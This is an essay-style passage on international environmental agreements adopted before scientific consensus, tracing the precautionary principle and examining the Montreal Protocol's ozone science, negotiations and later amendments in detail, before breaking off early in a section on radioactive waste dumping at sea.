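# Precautionary international agreements made before scientific consensus

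## What it means to regulate before the science is settled

International environmental agreements limit what states and companies may do to things that no single state controls, such as the upper atmosphere or the open sea. Most depend on some claim about harm, but in several agreements of the late twentieth century, states accepted restrictions while scientists still disagreed about whether an activity did harm, how it did so, or how badly. This reverses the usual account, in which researchers study a danger, come to agree about it and tell governments, which then negotiate limits.

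Six agreements fit this description, some better than others. In 1983 states suspended the dumping of radioactive waste at sea, and in 1993 they banned it. In 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that many scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. They agreed on a moratorium (a suspension, usually until a date or a review) on large driftnets, long nets that fishing fleets left hanging in the open ocean. The London Protocol of 1996 prohibited dumping any waste at sea that was not on a short list. The parties to OSPAR, the convention that protects the north-east Atlantic, banned sinking disused oil installations. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covered trade in genetically modified organisms, whose effects on wild nature were disputed and to some extent still are.

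International agreements made before scientific consensus are odd because restrictions cost money, and a government that would rather not pay can always point to the missing evidence. Something other than expert agreement must have made these negotiations succeed. Identifying it requires some care about what "expert agreement" means.

### Regimes, consensus and the experts whom governments ask

A *regime* is the set of rules, decision procedures and bodies by which states jointly govern an activity. The North Sea had one for pollution by the 1980s. The Oslo Convention covered dumping, the Paris Convention covered discharges from land, and each had a commission in which governments worked out common measures.

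*Scientific consensus* means broad agreement among the relevant experts on a stated question. In the case of ozone, experts agreed on one question while the next was still open. Morris, in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, a paper for an advocacy institute, writes that it became clear in late 1988 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, used in spray cans among other things) destroyed ozone. Scientists still had to work out how far and how fast the world needed to cut them.

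An *epistemic community* is a network of experts who share beliefs and policy aims on a problem and advise governments about it. The standard definition comes from the political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, tests for valid knowledge, and a common policy enterprise. One of the cases in the special issue is the experts who worked on nuclear arms control.

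Members of such a community have to share particular beliefs. Haas was explicit that a general faith in the scientific method is not enough, since people who share it can still read ambiguous data differently. It seems, then, that such a community could be united and well placed in ministries without representing a consensus, because it could still be a minority in its own field. Its members do not need to be natural scientists, although Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had looked only at groups of scientists.

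According to Haas, governments turn to these experts when they are unsure what their own interests are, which they often realize only after a crisis or shock. Some contributors to the special issue expected that officials would then defer to whoever could offer credible technical advice, while others expected leaders to accept only advice that served their existing goals.

Haas also conceded that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, political merits have tended to settle issues more than technical ones. His theory is therefore weakest in the situation that the six agreements share. Ozone complicates this, though, because it is one of the special issue's own success stories.

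### Four questions that experts can disagree about

"The science was unsettled" can mean at least four different things, and how daring an agreement looks depends on which was true.

Experts may disagree about the *mechanism*, meaning whether there is any process by which the activity could do harm. They may accept the mechanism but disagree about the *magnitude* of the harm. Only once someone has observed damage can they disagree about *attribution*, meaning whether the activity caused it. They may also disagree about the *remedy*, meaning which measure would reduce the harm.

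The North Sea in the 1980s shows all four at once. Ministers from eight coastal states and the European Commission met in Bremen for the International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea (1984), and they were fairly candid in their conclusions about what nobody knew. Industry was discharging new synthetic substances whose effects were undetermined, so the mechanism of harm was unknown. The magnitude varied by location, since the estuaries and coastal waters had suffered considerably but the central and northern parts of the sea did not seem to have. Attribution was difficult because pollutants arrived by river and air and from pipes and ships.

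The argument about remedies was partly about how much knowledge each one needed. One approach set quality objectives for the water and controlled discharges to meet them, which works only if scientists can say what quality is good enough. The other set uniform limits on emissions at the source, based on the best available technology, which regulators could apply without knowing precisely how much the sea could absorb. The ministers asked for studies comparing the two and left the political decision to a later conference.

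Agreement on one of the four questions does not bring agreement on the others. Chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1985 a British team reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Scientists then had a credible mechanism and a measured loss, but they had not agreed that CFCs caused the hole. Banning an activity stops whatever harm it does but may not settle the question of remedy, because waste kept out of the sea has to go somewhere else, and a substitute that looks safer may have hazards of its own.

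### From *Vorsorge* to Rio

The principle that governments most often cited when they acted without proof came from Germany, where lawyers call it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Vorsorge* means something like foresight or taking care in advance. In *Precautionary principle* (2021), the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's federal environment agency, contrasts it with the older duty of danger prevention, which requires authorities to stop damage that they can foresee with reasonable probability. Precaution starts earlier, when knowledge of the nature, extent, probability or cause of the damage is still incomplete. The federal government set out the idea in its 1976 environmental report and again in guidelines in 1986.

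Sources disagree about how much older the principle is. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, finds it in German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), a collection, follows the scholar Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen in tracing it to ideas of good household management in the 1930s. The collection describes that decade as the heyday of democratic socialism, which is a strange description because the Nazis governed Germany from 1933 on. The mid-1970s are the safer date, and *The Precautionary Principle in the International Arena*, a law-journal article, reports that most commentators accept it.

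West Germany then took the principle abroad through the North Sea conferences. At Bremen, the ministers reasoned that marine damage can be irreversible, or slow and expensive to repair, and that coastal states therefore "must not wait for proof of harmful effects before taking action". The word "precaution" came later, in the Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea's *Ministerial Declaration* (1987), which the same governments adopted in London. Its preamble accepts that controls on the most dangerous substances may be necessary before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" has established a causal link. This is a modest claim, since evidence is seldom absolutely clear. The operative part goes further. For substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things, the ministers agreed to cut emissions at the source wherever there was "reason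 to assume" harm to marine life, even with no evidence to prove the link. They called this the principle of precautionary action and set a target of reducing total inputs by about 50% between 1985 and 1995.

The conferences' decisions were not legally binding. OSPAR's *North Sea Conferences* describes them as political commitments, many of which governments later wrote into national regulations and binding conventions. Ministers at the International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea (1990), in The Hague, promised to keep applying the precautionary principle, and a conference on sustainable development in Bergen adopted it the same year.

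The "precautionary approach" became global in 1992, when governments at the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Principle 15 asks states to apply the approach widely, according to their capabilities. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Later negotiators quoted this wording most, and the objective of the Cartagena Protocol refers to it, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House, the protocol's information service.

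### Who has to show what

Principle 15 states the weak version of precaution, in which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay but states are not required to act. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, records that some philosophers read it this way, as a rule about which arguments count. A government that fully accepts Principle 15 can still refuse a measure because the threat isn't serious, because the measure costs too much for what it achieves, or because the country lacks the means.

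The strong version says that whoever wants to carry on an activity must show that it is safe. Its usual text is a 1998 statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote at the Wingspread Conference. They held that precautionary measures *should* be taken when an activity threatens harm, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof.

Wingspread was a private gathering, but the London ministers had accepted a form of the strong version eleven years earlier. They agreed that from 1 January 1989 nobody should dump any material in the North Sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and the competent international organisations had been shown that the material posed no risk. The same declaration softened this considerably by letting the dumping of sewage sludge continue for the time being, provided its contaminants did not rise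 above 1987 levels, and by allowing waste to be burned at sea until the end of 1994. Still, it contains a weak rule for chemicals in rivers and a strong one for cargoes of waste, so governments evidently did not feel they had to choose one version of precaution for everything.

The *burden of proof* is the duty to show harm before an activity is restricted, or to show safety before it is allowed. Whoever bears the burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive, so who bears it matters a great deal when the evidence will stay inconclusive for years. In 1976 Russell Peterson, a former DuPont chemist who chaired the US Council on Environmental Quality, argued for shifting the burden for CFCs: "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty." Morris quotes the line with approval.

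Critics reply that nobody can prove anything absolutely safe, so a strict rule of this kind would stop all progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a misreading, because who must provide proof is a separate question from how much proof is needed. A regulator can put the burden on a manufacturer and still accept reasonable evidence of safety. That seems right as a defence of the principle, but it is less convincing for texts that say "no risk", which, taken literally, is very close to the standard that the critics object to.

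Some arrangements divide the burden of proof between the two sides. According to the Umweltbundesamt, German law allows the state to respond proportionately to plausible or serious indications of a risk, even if it is not convinced that the risk is real. Whoever causes the risk must then refute those indications. One practical argument for moving at least part of the burden to the proponent is that it encourages research. A company has little reason to investigate its product's risks if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, but it has to investigate them if it needs approval.

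### Two ways of being wrong

A government makes a *false positive* when it restricts something harmless and a *false negative* when it fails to restrict something harmful. Asbestos is the standard example of a false negative. Regulators didn't act on the possible harm because they lacked proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, it was too late for many people. With the same evidence, a regulator who guards more strictly against one error will make more of the other. Better evidence reduces both errors, but it takes time to gather.

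Scientists have good reason to worry more about false positives than about missed connections, because a false finding, once accepted, misleads everyone who builds on it. A researcher therefore normally assumes that two things are unconnected until there is strong evidence otherwise, which means true connections may go unrecognised for a while. This is a problem for the experts-first account of treaties, because a government that waits for scientists to agree adopts their preference between the two errors, probably without considering whether it suits the problem at hand. Scientists can retract a mistaken paper, but a depleted fish stock or ozone layer may not recover on any useful timescale.

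Some defenders of precaution conclude that regulators should give extra weight to evidence of harm. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm objected that anyone who systematically discounts evidence on one side will form distorted beliefs, and in the long run may do more harm than good. I think the better reply, which several philosophers have made, is to separate what a regulator believes from what a regulator assumes while waiting for more evidence, as toxicologists routinely do.

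Regulators take the level of exposure that proved acceptable in animals and divide it by a safety factor, usually 100, so 50 milligrams becomes half a milligram for people. The factor is a placeholder that regulators can replace when they learn more, and using it doesn't require believing that people are a hundred times more sensitive than rats.

False positives also do harm, through lost products, wasted money and new hazards from whatever replaces a banned product. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein built a well-known critique of precaution on this point. A workable rule therefore has to set how much evidence justifies how much intervention. Alan Randall's 2011 proposal, summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives such a rule a general form with three thresholds: *E* for the strength of the evidence, *T* for the seriousness of the threat and *R* for the potency of the remedy.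 Once the evidence and the threat have both passed their thresholds, the government should respond with a remedy that passes the third. The thresholds depend on one another, so a cheap and reversible remedy needs less evidence, particularly if applying it will also teach regulators something about the threat.

Randall's letters correspond reasonably well to the four questions. *E* covers mechanism and attribution, *T* covers magnitude, and *R* is the remedy. Principle 15 specifies very little about these three terms. It describes *T* as "serious or irreversible", requires *R* to be cost-effective, and states only that *E* may fall short of full certainty. States had to negotiate how far short case by case.

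## The Montreal Protocol and the unexplained ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol had the strongest science behind it of the six agreements, and scholars still argue about whether it came before consensus. By 1987 almost every atmospheric chemist accepted the mechanism of ozone loss, but the size of the loss and the cause of the Antarctic hole were still unresolved.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

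Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, more than about 10 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1970 the chemist Paul Crutzen warned that nitrogen oxides could destroy stratospheric ozone. Scientists first worried about emissions from aircraft, and the US government studied whether fleets of supersonic airliners would release enough nitrogen oxides to matter.

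CFCs, by contrast, had looked like the safest of industrial chemicals. They don't burn, they are barely toxic, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they accumulate. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a short paper in *Nature* about what happens to them next:

1. Over several years, air currents carry a CFC molecule into the stratosphere. Once it is above much of the ozone, ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom (Cl).
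2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom comes out of step 3 unchanged and goes back to step 2, so it acts as a catalyst. Burgess (2015), in *Benchmarks*, gives the usual estimate that one chlorine atom can destroy 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. But chlorine spends much of its time in two stable compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which are called *reservoirs* and do not destroy ozone. The damage from a given quantity of CFCs therefore depends on how much of the chlorine is in the reservoirs at any time, which is much harder to determine than whether the cycle exists.

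CFCs also survive in the atmosphere for decades, some for about a century. If governments had waited until scientists measured the damage and then stopped all production immediately, chlorine from the CFCs already released would have kept destroying ozone for generations.

### Four estimates in eight years

Between 1976 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of the eventual global ozone loss if the world kept releasing CFCs at a roughly constant rate. In 1976 its most likely figure was about 7%, within a range of 2 to 20%. The estimate rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984.

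The revisions came mostly from laboratory work. In 1977 chemists found that a reaction between nitric oxide and a hydrogen compound ran much faster than they had thought, and this alone sharply raised the estimate of ozone loss. New measurements of other reactions lowered the estimate again in the early 1980s, and modellers also began to include other gases whose effects partly offset those of chlorine. None of this work cast much doubt on the cycle that Molina and Rowland had described, but the estimated loss changed by a factor of about five in five years.

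Some governments had acted in the meantime. The Academy's 1976 panel thought regulation would almost certainly be necessary but that the government could wait up to two years for better data. American consumers were already boycotting CFC spray cans, and US agencies did not wait for the science to settle. Alexander Schmidt, the head of the Food and Drug Administration, described the choice as "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". The agencies announced their intention to impose a ban in 1976, which is the year Morris gives for the ban itself. They issued the final rules in March 1978, and manufacturers had to stop using CFCs in most aerosols that December. Canada and several Nordic countries adopted similar bans.

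The aerosol ban was easy to accept because other propellants, pumps and roll-on deodorants already existed and were often cheaper, but it was only a partial answer. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, reports that total emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals stayed level from 1975 to 1984 because producers made up for lost aerosol sales by promoting new uses, such as cleaning electronics. Emissions then rose quickly from 1985 to 1987. Several of these writers took part in the ozone regime and are not neutral about it, but here they describe the limits of a measure they support.

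Aerosols also divided the negotiators, and each side proposed a measure that would have cost it little. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, which had already banned CFCs in spray cans, wanted a worldwide ban. The European Community, whose factories had capacity to spare, wanted a cap on production capacity. Governments therefore signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985 without any limits on CFCs. The Academy's latest figure was then the lowest it had ever published. The signatories promised to cooperate on research and monitoring, and they asked the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to start negotiations on a protocol that might contain limits.

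### Three explanations for the hole

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had been dropping sharply every spring. The October average had fallen by roughly 40% since the early 1970s. Scientists now define the hole as the area where ozone is below 220 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead (Rediff, *Ozone Layer Healing*, 2026). Halley Bay's October average was below 200 by 1984.

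The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had reported unusually low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, but few people noticed. Burgess repeats a well-known story that NASA's satellites had recorded the drop since 1976 and that NASA discarded the data as instrument error. NASA's researchers have disputed this, saying that the software marked the readings as suspect and that they were already checking them when the British paper appeared.

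No model had predicted anything like the ozone hole. Step 3 of the cycle needs free oxygen atoms, and the lower stratosphere over Antarctica has very few of them in early spring, when the sun has barely risen. According to the chemistry then in use, chlorine should have destroyed little ozone there. Farman's team blamed CFCs anyway, but they could not adequately explain how CFCs destroyed ozone that fast, and other researchers soon offered explanations that did not involve CFCs.

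Some meteorologists proposed that the winds had changed. If air from below, which contains little ozone, was rising into the polar stratosphere each spring, ozone readings would fall without any ozone being destroyed. Two NASA scientists suggested that solar activity, which had peaked around 1980, could have produced extra nitrogen oxides at high altitude that later sank and attacked the ozone layer. Susan Solomon, Rowland and others proposed a new kind of chlorine chemistry. Ice clouds form in the stratosphere in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and the reservoir compounds could react on the surface of the ice particles. These reactions would turn the stable chlorine into a form that the first spring sunlight splits into atoms.

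Measurements could distinguish between these explanations because each predicted different conditions. The solar explanation required high levels of nitrogen oxides, and the wind explanation required rising air. The ice-cloud explanation required high levels of chlorine monoxide and very low levels of nitrogen dioxide.

From August to November 1986, 18 scientists from four institutions, led by Solomon, took measurements at McMurdo Station in Antarctica. They found little nitrogen dioxide, which counted against the solar explanation, and far more active chlorine than normal chemistry would produce. They still concluded cautiously that the results "strongly suggest" that chemistry, and specifically man-made chlorine and bromine compounds, "probably plays an important role" in the hole (quoted in Morris). That caution seems about right for the evidence they had. Ground instruments could show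 that the chemistry was abnormal, but they couldn't show chlorine and ozone changing together inside the hole, and supporters of the wind explanation were not persuaded.

In August and September 1987, NASA flew a converted spy plane from Punta Arenas in southern Chile into the ozone hole at an altitude of about 18 kilometres. As the plane crossed the edge of the hole, James Anderson's instrument recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide. By mid-September, ozone fell steeply at the same place, and the curves for the two gases were close to mirror images, even in their small fluctuations. The best-known of these flights took place on 16 September, the day governments signed the protocol in Montreal. The scientists announced preliminary results on 30 September.

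On 15 March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA, reported on all the evidence and concluded that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the ozone hole. The panel also found that ozone loss outside Antarctica, until then only a forecast, had already occurred. From 1969 to 1986, ozone fell by 1.7 to 3% over the latitudes that include most of Europe and the United States, with larger losses in winter.

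### What governments signed in Montreal

In the Protocol's preamble, the parties recognised that emissions of certain substances "can significantly deplete" the ozone layer in a way that is likely to harm health and the environment, and said they were determined to take "precautionary measures". The preamble gives no figure for the ozone loss and does not mention Antarctica.

Sources differ on how many governments signed the Protocol on the first day, 16 September 1987. Morris counts 26 countries and the European Commission, and Burgess counts 46 countries. The United Nations' treaty records list 24 states and the European Economic Community for that day, and 46 is the total for the whole year in which the Protocol was open for signature.

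The Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine-containing chemicals used to fight fires. The parties had to freeze CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. They only had to freeze halon consumption at the 1986 level, starting in 1992. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and it weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a country could keep more of one CFC if it gave up more of another. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay every step by ten years.

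The Montreal Protocol's 50% cut was a negotiated compromise, not a figure derived from a model. The United States had initially asked for cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community had been willing to accept a freeze and later perhaps a cut of 20%.

The last step, from a 20% cut to a 50% cut, was automatic. Stopping it would have required a two-thirds vote by countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption. This put part of the burden of proof on the producers, since the cut would go ahead if the science stayed inconclusive.

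The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. A year after it took effect, parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties. Later they would ban imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and consider a ban on products made with them, such as electronics. A government that refused to join could go on making CFCs but would gradually lose its export markets. To keep a few enthusiastic countries from binding themselves alone, the Protocol could not take effect until it was ratified by at least 11 states representing two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

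The provision for review probably mattered most in the long run. The parties had to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, in light of new scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. They could then *adjust* the cuts for chemicals already on the list. If they couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption was enough, and the decision bound all parties, including those that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it.

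The parties had to strengthen the protocol almost immediately. Because CFCs last so long, halving emissions only slows their build-up. American government analysts calculated in 1988 that holding the main CFCs at their existing concentration would require an immediate emissions cut of about 85%. The cuts agreed in 1987 were inadequate even on the chemistry that the negotiators accepted, and even more so once chlorine was found to have caused the hole. The parties agreed in London in June 1990 to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

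### DuPont's three weeks in March

The American chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it publicly promised to stop if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. For the next decade it argued that no such evidence existed. Around 1980, when estimates of ozone depletion were about to fall and further regulation was becoming less likely, it wound down most of its research on substitutes.

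The American industry's position shifted in September 1986, when an industry group announced that it would support some international limit on CFCs. DuPont then backed a global limit and told regulators that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the price of CFCs rose enough to create a market for them. This changed the debate over limiting CFCs, because governments had until then mostly heard that no adequate substitutes existed for refrigeration and foam.

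Writers disagree about why DuPont changed its position. Some, including Europeans in the 1980s, suspected that it had a secret lead in substitutes and wanted a treaty that would give it the market. Edward Parson, whose *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) is the most detailed history of the regime, doubts this. The main substitutes were already known, were expensive, and still needed years of toxicity tests. Fear of another national ban seems a sufficient motive. American companies had lost their aerosol business in 1978, while their European competitors had largely kept theirs. The American companies feared that Congress or the courts would impose another such ban, whereas an international limit would at least apply to everyone.

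Morris writes that companies began to announce plans for a complete phase-out of CFCs in January 1988, in response to the Protocol. Some users of CFCs did so early in the year, but DuPont, the largest producer, refused. Three US senators asked the company to keep its 1975 promise, and on 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, had served on the panel and could explain its findings to the company's management. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

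The sequence is good evidence that scientific findings persuaded DuPont to support a phase-out, and that they had not yet done so when governments signed the Protocol six months earlier.

### Paying developing countries to join

China and India had not signed the protocol. Both expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerator, and CFCs were the cheap way to build one. The ten-year delay gave them time but no money, and in their view rich countries had caused nearly all of the problem.

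To address this, the London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund, which industrialised countries pay into. It covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning what a factory spends on converting beyond what it would have spent anyway. Developing and industrialised countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with a further $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The US government had at first opposed the fund because it feared setting a precedent for climate change, but it gave way shortly before the meeting.

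The Fund and the arguments about it have since grown. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports a record budget of $965 million for 2024–2026. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million for that period. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, reports that $335 million of this is unspent money from earlier years.

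### Was this action before consensus?

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the Protocol was plainly precautionary. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), he presents it as a case in which governments accepted real short-term costs to guard against unproven dangers. He also insists that the ozone hole did not decide the outcome. Its cause was unknown, so the negotiators set it aside and worked from the global models. Popular accounts generally say that the hole prompted the agreement. Burgess, for instance, writes that leaders and scientists "sprang into action" after the discovery, though he also notes that the Vienna Convention had already authorised the talks.

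In his own chapter on CFCs, Haas identifies the decisive actors as an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, mostly in UNEP and the American agencies. They believed the chlorine theory and favoured controls before the evidence was complete. In his account, the science was unsettled in general, but the people governments consulted largely agreed.

Karen Litfin objected in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that this gives scientists too much credit. She argues that the same findings could support a freeze, a phase-out or further research, depending on who presented them and how. In her account, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency who translated the science for negotiators shifted the discussion from predicted ozone loss, which kept changing, to the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere, which rose predictably with emissions. Litfin also doubts that delegates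 who had all seen pictures of the hole could leave it aside. In her view, it made them readier to accept a precautionary argument even though it proved nothing about CFCs. Reiner Grundmann, in *Transnational Environmental Policy* (2001), goes further and finds no scientific consensus in 1987. He describes two rival alliances of scientists, officials, companies and campaigners, and a victory for the one that favoured controls.

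Parson comes closest to saying that there was a consensus. He attributes the breakthrough to an international assessment that about 150 scientists completed in 1985 and published in early 1986 under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA and others. Until then, each side had cited whichever national report suited it. The new assessment was too authoritative for anyone to dismiss, and it shifted attention to growth in emissions. Steady emissions might do only modest damage, but every serious model predicted large ozone losses if emissions kept growing. A government could therefore accept that growth had to stop without deciding which estimate of the loss was correct.

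Separating the questions the experts had settled from those they had not resolves much of this disagreement. They agreed on the mechanism. Their agreement on magnitude was conditional, of the kind Parson describes, and concerned what unlimited growth in emissions would do. They had no firm agreement on attribution, because the McMurdo team's "probably" was the best available statement about the hole and the losses over populated regions had not been confirmed. Parson's account explains well why delegations stopped fighting over the science in 1986, but not why they agreed to halve emissions when the assessment most clearly supported stopping their growth. That decision is hard to explain without some element of precaution, and Litfin is probably right that the hole prompted part of it.

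Waiting for scientific agreement would also have carried a risk that nobody could see at the time. The Academy's four estimates seemed to be settling at a low figure by 1984, but all of them left out the reactions on ice clouds. A government that took the falling estimates as a sign of maturing science would have concluded that the problem was going away while the hole was forming.

### What the Protocol prevented

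To judge the decision, researchers have modelled a world without it. In the best-known of these "world avoided" studies, in 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA modelled the atmosphere with ozone-depleting emissions growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065, when sunlight in a city such as Washington would burn fair skin in about five minutes. Burgess cites UNEP's estimate of more than 20 million additional cancers and 130 million additional cataracts. He also writes that the ozone layer would have been ten times thinner by 2050, which looks like a slip, because UNEP claimed that the depletion would have been ten times greater.

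These results depend heavily on the assumed growth rate of emissions. Emissions had been level for the decade before 1985, and some countries and companies would surely have cut back once scientists had explained the hole, even without a treaty. Andersen and colleagues call unchecked growth of 3 to 3.5% a year an extreme scenario. The studies therefore show the damage the chemicals could have done, which is more than the Protocol alone prevented. Still, the forecasts available in 1987 were clearly too low, and the danger was greater than the one governments had acted on.

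The Protocol also slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Andersen and colleagues cite estimates that, compared with a scenario in which CFC use grew rapidly, the phase-out has prevented 0.1 to 0.2°C of warming so far and will have prevented 0.5 to 1°C by mid-century.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites projections from the 2022 assessment, the latest published in full. With current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NOAA, the US agency that helps produce the assessments, provides the next edition's Executive Summary in *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

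The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The cause was an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold air over the pole. Newman estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. Better evidence comes from *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, in which Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) compared the pattern of change across months and altitudes with the pattern that models predict from falling chlorine. They found a match that natural variation is very unlikely to produce. Attributing the recovery to its cause, as the Ozone Trends Panel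 had done for the damage, took nearly forty years.

### Illicit CFC-11 and the problem of substitutes

By 2010 the Protocol had banned nearly all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that its concentration in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, and leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not account for the increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency soon found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted to using CFC-11. In 2019 another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

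The Protocol's reporting system, in which governments declare what they produce, had missed all of this. Scientists detected it by measuring the air, but they could locate only part of the source because many regions have no monitoring stations nearby.

Other emissions are legal. The Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up as *feedstock*, the raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that feedstock emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

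The larger difficulty was that manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and have almost no effect on ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without controls, annual emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. HFCs generally warm the climate less than the CFCs they replaced, so the switch was still an improvement.

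The parties dealt with HFCs by amending the ozone treaty, although these gases are not an ozone problem. Under the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, industrialised countries are to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80 or 85% by the mid-2040s. The Ozone Secretariat expects these cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, while Andersen and colleagues cite a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

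One of these gases, HFC-23, is mostly an unwanted by-product of making other chemicals, and atmospheric measurements show more of it than governments report. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties asked their scientific panel for further analysis and encouraged countries to share observations voluntarily. They also discussed new monitoring stations for regions that have few, mainly in the Global South. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision on the stations.

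## Radioactive waste at sea, from the 1983 moratorium to the 1993 ban

Governments suspended the dumping of radioactive waste at sea in 1983 and banned it in 1993, although the specialists who assessed it repeatedly reported finding no significant harm. Later research on ozone, by contrast, strengthened the case for controls.

The United States began dumping radioactive waste at sea in 1946, about 80 kilometres off California, and a dozen other countries followed. European states packed their waste into steel drums with concrete or bitumen and dropped them from ships, mostly into water 3,000 to 5,000 metres deep. In CNRS Le Journal's *Atlantique*, Patrick Chardon, a French physicist who now studies the drums, says they contain things like gloves, laboratory equipment and samples, and, as far as he knows, no reactor fuel.

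According to OSPAR's *Historic Dumping of Low-Level Radioactive Waste in the North-East Atlantic*, a drum only had to reach the seabed intact and stay closed for a few years while the short-lived radionuclides (radioactive forms of an element) decayed. The rest would then leak out slowly and disperse in the ocean.

### The black list and the grey list

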